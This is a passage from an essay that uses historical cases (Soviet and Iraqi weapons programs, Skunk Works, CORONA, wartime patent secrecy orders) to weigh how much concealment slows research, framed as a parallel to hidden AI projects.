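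Some prisoners did scientific research. After the war, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky led radiation biology at a prison laboratory in the Urals. The medical laboratories that the authorities set up in ordinary camps are a less encouraging example. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016) argues that the camps distorted this science because researchers had to produce work that pleased their administrators. A false medical finding can survive for years, whereas a bomber that cannot reach its required speed will fail its trials regardless of what administrators want to hear.

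Exploratory research also fails often. Of the 13 jet projects Harrison counted, only Arkhip Lyulka's and Vladimir Uvarov's had produced workable engines by 1946. Funders had to tolerate the other 11 because they could not tell in advance which projects would succeed. A prisoner already convicted of sabotage would have had strong reasons to avoid a project with those odds.

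## Weapons programs hidden from inspectors

A government building a weapon that a treaty forbids has to hide the whole effort, whereas the Soviet government could show off its bombers while hiding the prisoners who designed them. Discovery of a banned program can bring inspections, sanctions or an air raid. Such programs are the closest historical parallels to a hidden AI project. Many of them failed, and scholars mostly blame how governments organized and managed the work. Secrecy is part of that explanation, but it is hard to say how large a part.

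### Skill that people learn from each other

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), a study of past biological weapons programs, makes the most direct case that hiding a program damages its research. She expanded it into a book in 2014, drawing on interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American programs. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed the book and published her reply in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

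She thinks the biological material, scientific papers and equipment needed to make a weapon are fairly easy to get but hard to use. Using them takes skills that no document fully records, especially in biology, because living things behave unpredictably. She therefore rejects the common belief that anyone who has them can make a weapon.

Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. A technician could explain some of it, but only if a colleague is there to notice where she departs from the written instructions. Other skills are too complex to explain, or so habitual that she doesn't know she has them, and a newcomer may need to work beside her for years to learn them. In a large project the knowledge is also spread across a team, so a government can't acquire all of it by hiring one expert.

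Such skills are easily lost, as the United States found in the early 2000s when it tried to remake a foam it had already produced for the warheads of its Trident missiles. Many specialists had retired since the end of the Cold War, and the work ran into difficulties and rising costs. The example shows that tacit knowledge matters even when a government is repeating its own work, but secrecy did not cause the loss.

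People pass on tacit knowledge best when they work close together, move between teams and trust one another. A government that fears discovery tends to scatter its laboratories, limit contact between them and pick staff for loyalty over skill. On this account, hiding a program slows its research by separating the people who need to learn from one another.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, is a small example. It moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji because of security worries, and the move caused a delay and a loss of tacit knowledge. But the cult failed at every stage, so it would probably have failed in Tokyo too.

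Most of this argument also applies to open programs, which depend on tacit knowledge too and can manage it badly. The American biological weapons program ran for 27 years, until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Its contents were secret, but no treaty banned the work then, so it did not have to hide from inspectors. It had expertise and good facilities but never produced a weapon that suited the military. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames its low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganizations. If a program with little need to hide could do this badly, we can't attribute all of a covert program's failure to concealment.

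### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, and at about the same time began a large new program that violated it. Part of the research took place in Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian work. The new program's purpose was to apply genetic engineering, which was then new, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

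Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about the main decisions. Some of its scientists still learned about the program's plans from military scientists, who talked while they worked or relaxed together. As at Los Alamos, people got around some of the formal restrictions, so the restrictions may have done less harm than the written rules suggest.

According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Soviet authorities decided not to create direct links between institutes, so that each person would know little about the whole program. But a team that developed something in a laboratory needed to keep talking to the people who would produce it in larger amounts, because new problems appeared at each step. Without those links, moving work from laboratories to production sites led to long delays, repeated failures and extra costs. The great distances between facilities made these problems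 worse.

In her reply to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says some directors ran innovative institutes, but the program was too fragmented for their advances to spread. Such isolated institutes probably also duplicated one another's work, but there is much better evidence for delays and poor transfer of knowledge than for duplication.

The program was also very expensive for what it achieved. Her book estimates its cost at $35 billion over about sixty years, compared with about $700 million for the American program. By the 1960s the two programs had achieved similar results, although the Soviet one had started 20 years earlier. In its last two decades the Soviet program grew enormously but never produced weapons based on genetically engineered agents, which had been its main goal.

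Evading the treaty can't have caused the slow progress before the 1960s, because the treaty did not exist yet. Stalin's purges and his support for Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories damaged Soviet biology for decades, are more likely causes.

The failure after 1972 fits her argument better, but the program had also taken on a much harder task. According to Zilinskas, Soviet biology was in poor shape at the time, and biologists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering partly to get the field accepted. An open Soviet program might have failed too. She is probably right that covertness hurt the work, but comparing the program before and after 1972 can't show how much.

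### How the Soviet program produced anything

Despite these problems, the Soviet program produced a great deal. In her introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden cites a defector's account of "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and one of the reviewers, asks how the program accomplished anything if its organization was as bad as the book claims.

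Hymans suggests that fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists in the huge Soviet program some protection from Moscow, while scientists in Iraq's small biological program had "nowhere to hide" from Saddam Hussein. This resembles Joseph and Poznansky's idea that secrecy can protect research from an early veto, but here the protection would come from barriers between groups.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists had little autonomy, because the KGB, the Communist Party and the state-run trade unions had representatives in every facility. She credits the program's achievements to the country's earlier research and to a few directors and politicians who overcame the program's structure. Both views could be partly right, since fragmentation might have protected a good director from interference while keeping his results from everyone else.

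They also disagree about what counts as success. By her definition, a program succeeds once it has developed and tested a complete biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. The Soviet Union and the United States reached that point, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo did not. Hymans objects that a program can be very dangerous long before then. An accidental leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown toward the city. By her account, the weapon was still in development at the time. A covert program may therefore endanger the public years before it produces the weapon its sponsor wants.

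### Iraq before 1991

Iraq's hidden nuclear program came closer to success than its biological one. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then worked secretly on a bomb for most of the decade while international inspectors kept visiting its declared sites. The Gulf War stopped the work in early 1991. According to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, a summary of research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq "almost managed" to build a bomb and Libya "did not come close".

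Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, argues that the Iraqi and Libyan states were too weak to manage a nuclear weapons program. Neither dictator knew anything about nuclear science, and their scientists chose what to tell them. The scientists usually ran the programs without interference, but did not always know what they were supposed to do. Iraqi scientists joked that they were working on "unclear physics". Eden adds that fear of the two dictators led scientists and officials to give unrealistic estimates of their progress.

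Hymans also considers management the main problem, but he mostly blames leaders who undermined their own scientists. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he finds that nuclear weapons projects have progressed more slowly and failed more often since the 1970s, and he gives international efforts to stop them some of the credit. In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), he names Iraq as a clear case of a politicized bureaucracy stifling professional work. His contrasting case is China, which also developed its bomb in great secrecy. According to a Carnegie Endowment book review (2013), the gifted manager Nie Rongzhen had the freedom to run China's program well, and it tested a device after about five years.

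Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests that Saddam supervised his scientists too little, while Hymans's theory suggests that leaders like him interfered too much. Saddam could have done both at different times. Secrecy is not the main cause in either account.

Sanctions can't explain much of the delay either. The United Nations imposed its broad embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the bombing began only about five months later. Before the embargo, export controls may have made some purchases harder. Any time Iraq spent disguising the buyer counts toward the concealment penalty, but an open program would have faced export controls too, probably stricter ones.

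Secrecy probably made it harder for Saddam to find out how his weapons program was going, because a ruler with a hidden program has few independent experts to ask whether his scientists are exaggerating. But Saddam also fragmented the rest of his government to keep power in his own hands, as CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* describes, so he might have managed an open program just as badly. Concealment can't explain why Libya got much less far than Iraq, since both programs were hidden. Both countries also had dictators, but Gaddafi had dismantled most of Libya's institutions.

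### Hiding as a nuclear strategy

*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) sorts governments' pursuit of nuclear weapons into four strategies. A government can hedge, keeping the option open without committing to a bomb. It can sprint, building one openly and as fast as possible. It can do the work under the protection of a larger ally. Or it can hide, trying to build a bomb before anyone discovers the effort.

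According to a review from NDU Press (2024), only major powers can sprint, because nobody can easily stop them. Isolated governments hide their programs because they have no better option, even though hiding risks sanctions or attack. Narang thinks the pressure to hide helps the rest of the world. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), he says hiding will "force inefficiencies into the process", which gives other governments more time to detect a program.

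According to MIT News, South Africa is the only country to have built a bomb while hiding its program. Iraq and Libya tried and failed. The NDU Press review also names Taiwan and South Korea as countries for which hiding was the only option, and neither has a bomb. That makes one success in five, or a lower rate if there were other failures.

The rate also depends on whether North Korea counts as a hider. The IndraStra article describes its "secretive development process" as a success, but MIT News lists it among the countries that built weapons with a larger ally's support. Including it would raise the rate from 20 to 33 percent.

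A low success rate would not show that hiding caused the failures. Governments that hide weapons programs often have weak institutions, few allies and little money, which would make any large project harder. Hymans's comparison over time has a related problem. He dates the decline in efficiency to around 1970, when weaker states started trying to build bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, also took effect in 1970. Later programs therefore had worse management and more reason to hide, and either the management or the hiding could have slowed them.

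### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in 1993, after the country had dismantled them. South Africa's success shows that a government can complete a difficult technical program while hiding it.

But South Africa had less to hide than Iraq did. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1991, so for most of the program it did not have to let inspectors examine all its nuclear work. It had also announced in 1970 that it could enrich uranium. The government could therefore do some of the work openly and hide only its purpose. That may have spared its scientists much of the separation that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

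Foreign governments also strongly suspected that South Africa had a nuclear weapons program. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a site in the Kalahari desert that South Africa was preparing for a nuclear test. Foreign pressure made the government abandon the test, but it continued the program.

The country's hidden biological weapons program did much worse, at least by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's standard. She says that it was completely free of political and military control and that its director used this freedom for personal gain. The same government hid both programs, so secrecy alone can't explain why their results differed. Hymans adds that the biological program succeeded in its main task, supplying weapons for assassinations. The two programs had such different aims that comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much leadership mattered.

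### Programs that outsiders missed

Historians can only study the hidden programs they know about, and those may not be typical. Suppose 20 governments ran covert programs and half succeeded. If outsiders eventually discovered nine of the ten failures but only three of the ten successes, the success rate among known programs would be 25 percent, while the true rate was 50 percent.

This problem seems most serious for biological weapons, because a government can keep them without revealing them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Biopreparat's first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed in 1989 that the Soviet program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. By then the program had been violating the treaty for well over a decade. The Ministry of Defense ran a larger and more important part of it, which Zilinskas notes is still unknown to outsiders.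 Most of what historians know about poor transfer between sites comes from people on the civilian side. The military institutes may have worked better or had the same problems.

Successful nuclear programs are harder to keep secret forever, because a government that wants to deter its enemies usually has to let them know it has a bomb. A small project that made little progress before its sponsor quietly gave up might leave almost no trace. The known record of nuclear weapons programs could therefore miss failures and make secret programs look more successful than they were.

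Counting failures also groups together programs that ended for different reasons. American pressure helped persuade Taiwan and South Korea to stop. Libya agreed to give up its program in 2003, and Iraq lost a war over Kuwait. None of these governments got a bomb, but that does not show how quickly their scientists would have worked in an open program. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* finds that at least half the nuclear weapons projects begun since 1970 have definitively failed. This is strong evidence that such projects are difficult, but much weaker evidence of how much concealment hinders them.

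If concealment delayed Iraq's program by even one year, that delay could have kept it from succeeding before the war. But foreign governments went to war for reasons other than discovering the full program, and Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraq as an example of a growing danger that outsiders can miss. Iraq's failure owed a good deal to luck, and a government trying to restrict hidden research could not count on the same luck.

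### Skills and computer code

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is strongest for work with living organisms, where the same instructions can give different results in different laboratories. She contrasts living organisms with nuclear materials, whose physical properties are predictable. Software is even more predictable, because a researcher at a second site can run an exact copy of a program. If the original team used ordinary version control, the researcher can also see every change the team made, whereas people in biology laboratories often change a procedure as they go without recording it.

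A hidden project whose main product is code should therefore lose less when its sites are far apart. It can also check some claims more easily. A biologist who fakes a result to please a frightening boss may not be found out for months, but on a software project, a colleague with the code and enough compute can rerun a suspicious test, sometimes within hours.

Code does not record everything a team knows, though. It may show that an engineer changed a setting, but not which ten settings she tried first or why she distrusted a result that looked good. People who build large systems also develop a sense of which problems to worry about, and a newcomer may learn that faster by working next to them than by reading their files. Discussing biological weapons in a George Mason University podcast (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new technologies, including AI, do not remove the need for expertise,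 because they create problems that take new expertise to solve.

How much a covert software project loses to compartmentalization would depend heavily on who could see the code and the records of failed experiments. If its leaders shared both across all sites, they could avoid much of the trouble Biopreparat had moving work between institutes. But any researcher could then copy nearly the whole project and leave with it, a risk Soviet leaders had reduced by keeping their institutes apart.

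## Secret aircraft and satellite projects that moved fast

A few secret projects finished so quickly that secrecy can't have slowed them much. The best known come from Lockheed's Skunk Works, a workshop in Burbank, California, where the engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson led the team that built the XP-80 jet fighter during the Second World War and later the U-2 spy plane. Lockheed was also the main contractor for CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, which took much longer and failed many times before it worked.

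All three projects hid their work from outsiders. As at Los Alamos, the people designing the machines could talk to one another.

### How the Skunk Works worked

In May 1943 Army officials invited Lockheed to design a fighter around a British jet engine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *TOP SECRET*, Johnson promised a prototype in 180 days and assembled 23 engineers and 105 production workers in a guarded shop and under a circus tent.

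By the time of the U-2, Johnson kept his designers within 50 feet of the assembly line. When mechanics had trouble building a part, the engineers gathered them around the drafting tables, and together they could usually fix the design within hours. The engineers penciled the changes onto the drawings instead of typing memos. In the Soviet biological weapons program, by contrast, one institute developed a process and a distant one struggled to scale it up.

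The workshop also had little paperwork with its customers. Ortensie's *75th Anniversary of the P-80* says the Army issued a letter contract, a short preliminary agreement, six days after receiving Lockheed's XP-80 proposal. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* says projects began on a handshake and that the formal XP-80 contract arrived four months after work had started, which makes the arrangement sound looser than it was.

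It is less clear how much the production workers knew. Coletti's Combat Aircraft, an enthusiast's website, claims that only five of the more than 130 people on the XP-80 knew it was a jet. That can't be right if it includes the designers, because the 23 engineers had to know what they were designing. The claim is more believable for people making individual parts, who, like the laundry workers at Oak Ridge, needed to know little about the project.

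### The XP-80 and the U-2

Lockheed took 143 days to deliver the XP-80, which is the famous figure, and 196 days to fly it. Coletti dates the start to 26 June 1943 and the delivery to 16 November. Estes describes how, within two days of delivery, the air inlet ducts collapsed during a ground test and damaged the engine. The replacement did not arrive from Britain until late December, and the aircraft first flew on 8 January 1944. Ortensie dates the first engineering work to May, so even the 196 days may leave out some of the work.

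Secrecy doesn't seem to have caused the accident. Coletti's Combat Aircraft reports that police detained the British engineer who delivered the engine because Lockheed officials could not vouch for him. But it also says he had warned Lockheed about the aircraft's skin, and the company apparently didn't take his advice.

Although the prototype was built quickly, the fighter arrived too late to matter in the war. According to Ortensie, only two of the aircraft contributed to the war effort, on limited reconnaissance flights from Italy.

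President Eisenhower approved the U-2 on 24 November 1954. Lockheed delivered the first one to a remote test site on 25 July 1955, and it flew in early August, just over eight months after approval. The Air Force had earlier rejected Lockheed's design in favor of others, including Bell's X-16, whose prototype was not due until the spring of 1956.

The X-16 was secret too, so secrecy can't explain why Lockheed was faster. The differences between the two aircraft explain more. Air Force officials liked the X-16 because it had two engines and an armored cockpit and could fly several kinds of mission. The U-2 only had to carry a camera above 70,000 feet. Johnson gave it one engine, bolted on the wings and tail as glider builders do, and made the structure much weaker than a combat aircraft's.

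Secrecy did help the U-2 get around normal purchasing rules. The director of the CIA could legally spend money without the usual vouchers. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the CIA official Richard Bissell mailed a check for $1.25 million to Johnson's home on 21 February 1955. Lockheed had been working for about three months when the formal contract followed in March. The CIA also told Lockheed what the aircraft had to do and left out most of the Air Force's rigid technical specifications. A government could give an open project the same freedoms, but it would have to defend them to rival companies and Congress.

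The project also got priority for scarce supplies. The Air Force diverted engines to it that it was buying for bombers and other aircraft. Shell developed a special fuel that used the same petroleum byproducts as its fly spray, and producing the fuel caused a nationwide shortage of the spray. Johnson's engineers were soon working 65 hours a week.

Secrecy did slow work on the U-2 somewhat. Johnson had to take engineers off other Lockheed projects without telling their supervisors why. When he ordered altimeters that could read up to 80,000 feet from a company whose instruments only went up to 45,000, CIA security officers had to brief several of its officials and invent a cover story about rocket planes. The U-2 still arrived on time and under budget.

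### CORONA's failures

CORONA was a satellite designed to photograph the Soviet Union and drop the exposed film back to Earth in a capsule. It began as part of WS-117L, a much larger Air Force satellite program that was behind schedule by the end of 1957. According to a history released by the CIA (1995), officials split off CORONA, the part most likely to work soon, and gave it to a joint CIA and Air Force team. Eisenhower approved the project in April 1958.

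*Corona Comes in From the Cold*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Corona's first launch attempt, on 21 January 1959, ended when small rockets on the upper stage fired too early. daviddarling.info's *Corona satellite* counts 12 failed launches after that attempt, followed by a thirteenth that reached orbit without a camera. The fourteenth returned film in a capsule that an aircraft caught in midair near Hawaii on 19 August 1960, 28 months after Eisenhower approved the program. That mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. Even so, the CIA considered only 12 of the first 30 missions, through 1962, productive.

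Bissell, who ran CORONA for the CIA, called the work "a most heartbreaking business". If a test aircraft malfunctions and gets home, the pilot can describe what happened and engineers can inspect the damage. A failed satellite never came back, so CORONA's engineers had to work out the cause from radio signals, change something and launch again. If the next one failed too, they knew they had guessed wrong. A public satellite program would have had the same problem.

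Hiding the satellite's purpose created extra work. The public could see the rockets take off, so the government announced a scientific program called Discoverer, supposedly to test space vehicles and carry animals. The government also pretended to cancel the camera satellite, which infuriated contractors who didn't know it would continue.

The cover story required extra rockets. The team had planned on 12 boosters, then found it needed four more for testing and three for animal flights to support the cover story. The cover flights made up three of the 19 planned launches, or about 16 percent. Only one animal mission flew, and it failed. The team had to ask Eisenhower for more money, partly to pay for the extra launches. The CIA history contains no information on whether the cover flights delayed the cameras.

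People inside the project shared information easily. Bissell and his Air Force counterpart, Osmond Ritland, met the suppliers every month to discuss progress and problems, especially where one company's equipment had to fit another's. Bissell said so few people were involved that they could decide things "quickly and cleanly". The informality caused trouble later because nobody had written down exactly who was responsible for what, and by 1963 the CIA and the Air Force were fighting over control.

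### Did secrecy buy patience?

Discoverer survived twelve failures in a row, which might have killed an ordinary project. Newspapers could report the failures, though not that the satellites were for spying, so secrecy didn't save the project by hiding its failures.

That difference mattered mostly for diplomacy. According to the CIA history, the program's managers feared that the government might cancel CORONA if people identified it as a reconnaissance satellite, because many countries objected to overhead spying. The cover story probably protected the project from this. It also kept critics from adding up what the government was spending on missions that returned no photographs.

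The sponsors had other good reasons to persist, though. They badly wanted to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and they expected Soviet defenses to stop the U-2 eventually. In May 1960 the Soviets shot one down, which made a replacement urgent. Open programs can also survive a run of failures when leaders care enough. NASA's Ranger spacecraft failed six times in public view before one sent back close-up pictures of the Moon in 1964.

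### Who takes the blame for a risky idea

Joseph and Poznansky explain more precisely how secrecy could help, and they test their explanation partly on CORONA. In their model of shared blame, a researcher can run a risky pilot study secretly and ask her manager to deploy the device only if the results are good.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the manager expected to gain 1.2 units from a pilot and the researcher 2.55. Each would accept blame for running it only up to the amount they expected to gain. A pilot that carries 1 unit of blame can therefore go ahead openly, one that carries 2 can happen only in secret, and one that carries 3 won't happen at all.

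This gap depends on investigators blaming bystanders less than the people who made the decision. If they blamed both equally, the researcher's limit would also fall to 1.2 and she would have no use for secrecy. She also gains nothing from secrecy when the idea looks so good that the manager would approve it anyway, or so bad that she doesn't think a pilot project could change his mind.

The arrangement can also fail because only the researcher sees the results of a secret pilot. If the device is worth 4 units, the manager would not deploy it, since he would take 6 units of blame. The researcher would take only 1.5, so she has a reason to exaggerate its value. Joseph and Poznansky think managers can solve this by hiring "unscrupulous patriots", people who are untroubled by a controversial experiment but would hate to see their country deploy something harmful or useless. Such people sound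 hard to recruit reliably.

The first case is MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to learn mind control, which began in 1953 under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb. His team secretly gave people LSD without their consent. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, exempted the project's money from normal financial controls and avoided learning the details. Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, died after the team gave him LSD without his knowledge. Dulles then criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter, but investigators did not examine the whole program. About a decade after the program began, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to use.

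MKULTRA fits the model's prediction that managers will choose not to look. There is less evidence about motives, because Gottlieb never explained why he hid the details and he destroyed the files. The case also counts against secret research, because secrecy protected years of abuse that produced nothing the CIA could use. An open review would probably have stopped the experiments much sooner.

In the CORONA case, the open institution is the Air Force. Its secretary, Donald Quarles, thought the technology was too uncertain to fund properly and would not let the WS-117L team build even a mockup without his approval. Some team members then devised a plan called Second Story, in which the Air Force would publicly cancel the satellite and the CIA would secretly restart it. As the model predicts, they sought secrecy to get around a veto.

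But nobody took the model's next step of flying a secret pilot and then showing Eisenhower the results. He approved CORONA before its first launch, after the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had changed American leaders' minds about space. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case. CORONA is therefore stronger evidence for the general idea that secrecy can protect a project from its opponents than for the model's particular mechanism.

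Their third case, the U-2, has a similar weakness. The Air Force rejected Lockheed's design, but a small advisory panel under Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, recommended it to the president. The panel worked discreetly, which may have helped. But Lockheed mainly benefited from having a second possible customer, which it could have had without secrecy.

### The Navy's A-12

The Navy's A-12, unrelated to Lockheed's spy plane of the same name, was a stealth attack aircraft designed to fly from carriers. In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop it. The Navy ran the A-12 as a special access program, with the type of restriction that the Defense Science Board's task force had criticized in 1970.

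In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 program was on track. Within weeks, its two contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the price ceiling by more than they could afford. Cheney cancelled the program in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown.

In the Navy's own inquiry, finished in November 1990, the lawyer Chester Paul Beach Jr. found that cost analysts had already seen signs of a large overrun. He blamed a culture of optimism for the failure to act on them. The analysts had clearances, which suggests that restricted access was not the main problem, although it does keep out independent people who might notice trouble. Secrecy may also have made it easier to keep the figures from others, but managers of unclassified projects suppress bad forecasts too.

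The companies complained instead that the government had failed to share what it knew about stealth from earlier secret aircraft, including Lockheed's F-117 and Northrop's B-2. If that was true, compartmentalization left engineers on one secret program struggling with problems that engineers on another had already solved. The companies also had a strong financial reason to make this claim, because the government wanted about $1.35 billion back. The courts never decided who was right, because a trial of the claim would have exposed military secrets, and the Supreme Court left the question unresolved in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* in 2011.

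The F-117 was a Skunk Works aircraft. A secret workshop like Skunk Works can share everything among its own staff and still keep its knowledge from the next program that needs it. Measuring only the workshop's speed would miss that loss.

### What the fast projects had in common

The Skunk Works was small, well funded and largely free to make its own decisions, and any of these could explain its speed. In *Skunk Works*, Milgrom (2016) suggests that creating such an operation may have required both the Nazi threat and Johnson's peculiar character. The Skunk Works is therefore a bad guide to what secrecy does for a typical team.

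The Mustang fighter was also developed quickly, but without this kind of secrecy, as an ordinary commercial sale to Britain in wartime. North American Aviation rolled out the prototype in 1940, still without its engine, a little over 100 days after the order. The Mustang used a piston engine and the XP-80 a jet, so the comparison isn't clean, but the Mustang makes it hard to argue that a project must be secret to move quickly.

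Secrecy probably helped most by giving Johnson and Bissell an excuse to keep people out. An open project with the same independence might have been slightly faster, because it would have needed no cover stories. But it might not have kept that independence for long once generals, rival firms and members of Congress could ask to visit.

A small team could also understand the whole machine. Johnson knew why the U-2's wings were so light, how much the camera weighed and where it would fit, so he could make trade-offs between them without asking permission to see anyone's work. CORONA was spread across several companies, but their representatives could agree on how the parts would connect at a monthly meeting. Szilard's colleagues had no such meeting when they were guessing how far apart to put the reactors at Hanford.

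The goals were also clear. Engineers could tell whether an aircraft had reached 70,000 feet or a capsule had returned with usable film. Their problems were difficult, but they knew what a solution would look like and usually which group needed it. A team looking for a new scientific idea has less to guide it, so the speed of the Skunk Works is little evidence of how secrecy affects that kind of search.

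The U-2's managers recognized that secrecy could slow the work. James Baker, a Harvard astronomer who designed the aircraft's camera lenses, was also designing lenses for other customers, and some of that work was unclassified. Herbert Miller of the CIA told him to work on the U-2 lenses in the open and leave the papers unclassified, because Miller thought the work would go faster and attract less attention that way.

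## Secrecy orders on inventions and scientists cut off from foreign research

There were no similar open programs to compare the secret ones with, and Harrison's counts of Soviet paperwork measured only one burden of secrecy. Economists have made fairer comparisons by studying thousands of inventions and scientists. In their studies, some people faced secrecy while similar people faced it for less time or not at all.

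### Wartime orders on American inventions

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office stop processing an application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publication might harm national defense. The office issued more than 11,000 of these secrecy orders during World War II. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced about three quarters of them through government archives.

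An inventor could not appeal a secrecy order. Anyone who disobeyed one could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. Reviewers from four government agencies read the applications. A single reviewer could trigger an order, but all four agencies had to agree to lift one early. About one application in 25 received an order, but in radar the share was over 60 percent in the peak year.

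The secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations (references in later patents) as typical patents from the same field and year. Economists often use citations to judge a patent's influence. At the time, patent examiners added most of them to show which earlier inventions a new one resembled. The higher count doesn't show that secrecy made the inventions more influential, because reviewers had picked out the more important ones to keep secret.

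Gross got around this problem by using the fact that the Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders at once, on 30 November 1945. How long an invention stayed secret therefore depended mostly on when its inventor had applied. An order delayed a 1940 application by about two and a half years and a 1945 application by hardly any time. If long secrecy does harm, secret patents filed in 1940 should do worse, relative to ordinary patents filed the same year, than those filed in 1945.

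This comparison works only if reviewers chose inventions in much the same way throughout the war. Gross found little sign that their standards had changed. His results cover radar, synthetic rubber and many other technologies, but he left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret after 1945.

### What the affected firms did next

After the war, firms tended to leave the fields in which they had received many secrecy orders. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that the government made secret, the firm was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field between 1946 and 1950. The difference was still about 2.5 points in the late 1950s. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the drop was about 6.7 points in the same five years. Firms with the highest share of secret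 applications account for most of the pattern.

The firms that left were mainly those without research contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which funded much of the country's wartime science. Its contractors showed no clear change. They had a government customer for their inventions, and they could ask permission to share secret ones with military suppliers. Other firms could offer an invention to the government and hope for payment later, but they could neither sell nor protect the research they had paid for.

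A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping its new ideas as trade secrets. Gross thinks the firms did cut or redirect their research, because large firms would probably have reacted most if only legal strategy had changed. That inference is reasonable, but patent records can't confirm it.

He also looked for secret inventions in the product catalogs of Du Pont, which built the Hanford reactors and received more secrecy orders than any other chemical firm. He searched five catalogs for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

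The orders therefore seem to have kept some products off the market for a few years. Du Pont may have held back its own inventions, or other firms may have been unable to license theirs to Du Pont. Another company could still have sold customers a different chemical that did the same job.

### A few missing years of follow-on inventions

Long secrecy also seems to have reduced how many later inventions built on a secret one. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citation than patents that reviewers had considered and cleared. Secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to receive one, as expected if reviewers chose the better inventions and the orders ended too soon to do harm. The difference between the two years is about 13 points, or about 15 percent of the overall 86 percent share of patents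 that received at least one citation.

The gap came from citations in patents filed three or four years after the original application and faded among later patents. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently lose the secret ones. Other inventors could find those once the orders ended.

However, the effect disappears when government contractors are included. Contractors' patents showed no detectable loss, perhaps because the people most likely to use them could get permission to see them. The official citation record begins only in 1947, so it omits any follow-on inventions patented before then. As a check, Gross counted how often new technical words from patent titles appeared in later patent titles, and found a similar pattern.

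The total effect of the secrecy orders on American invention is unclear. The fields with the most orders were growing quickly before the war and continued to do so afterwards. They might have grown faster without the orders, but there was no comparable group of fields to test this against.

### Whether the orders kept the secrets

Gross also used the new technical words to test whether the orders kept inventions secret. If secret inventions had leaked into print, words from their titles should have spread through books and other patents during the war. Until 1945 these words were no more common than new words from ordinary patents. Their use then jumped in patents and in the books Google has scanned, and stayed higher until at least 1955.

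This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print, which is a large part of external secrecy, but much weaker evidence that they kept inventions from foreign governments. A search of American books would not have turned up a radar design copied by a spy, or the plans Klaus Fuchs gave to the Soviet Union.

### Peacetime orders from 1982 to 2000

A 1951 law let the government issue secrecy orders in peacetime. Each order lasts a year, but the requesting agency can renew it indefinitely. In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under such orders. Unlike Gross, the three economists could compare secrecy with ordinary publication and observe follow-on inventions while the orders were still in force.

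Nobody can cite a patent they are not allowed to see, so the study examined the older, public patents on which the secret inventions had built.

Suppose two antenna patents from 1984 have each received three citations by 1988. That year, one inventor improves the first antenna and receives a secrecy order, while another improves the second and publishes normally. Anyone can still cite both original patents. If the second attracts more citations over the next few years, the likely reason is that other inventors could read about its improvement and build on it.

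To make such pairs, the economists first matched each secret patent with published ones from the same year and technical class. They then matched the older patents that these built on by year, class, American or foreign ownership, and number of citations before the secrecy order. They dropped secret patents that had foreign owners or no match. They also dropped orders of three years or less, since ordinary patents stayed unpublished for about two years anyway. This left 505 older patents for the secret inventions and 1,244 for the published ones.

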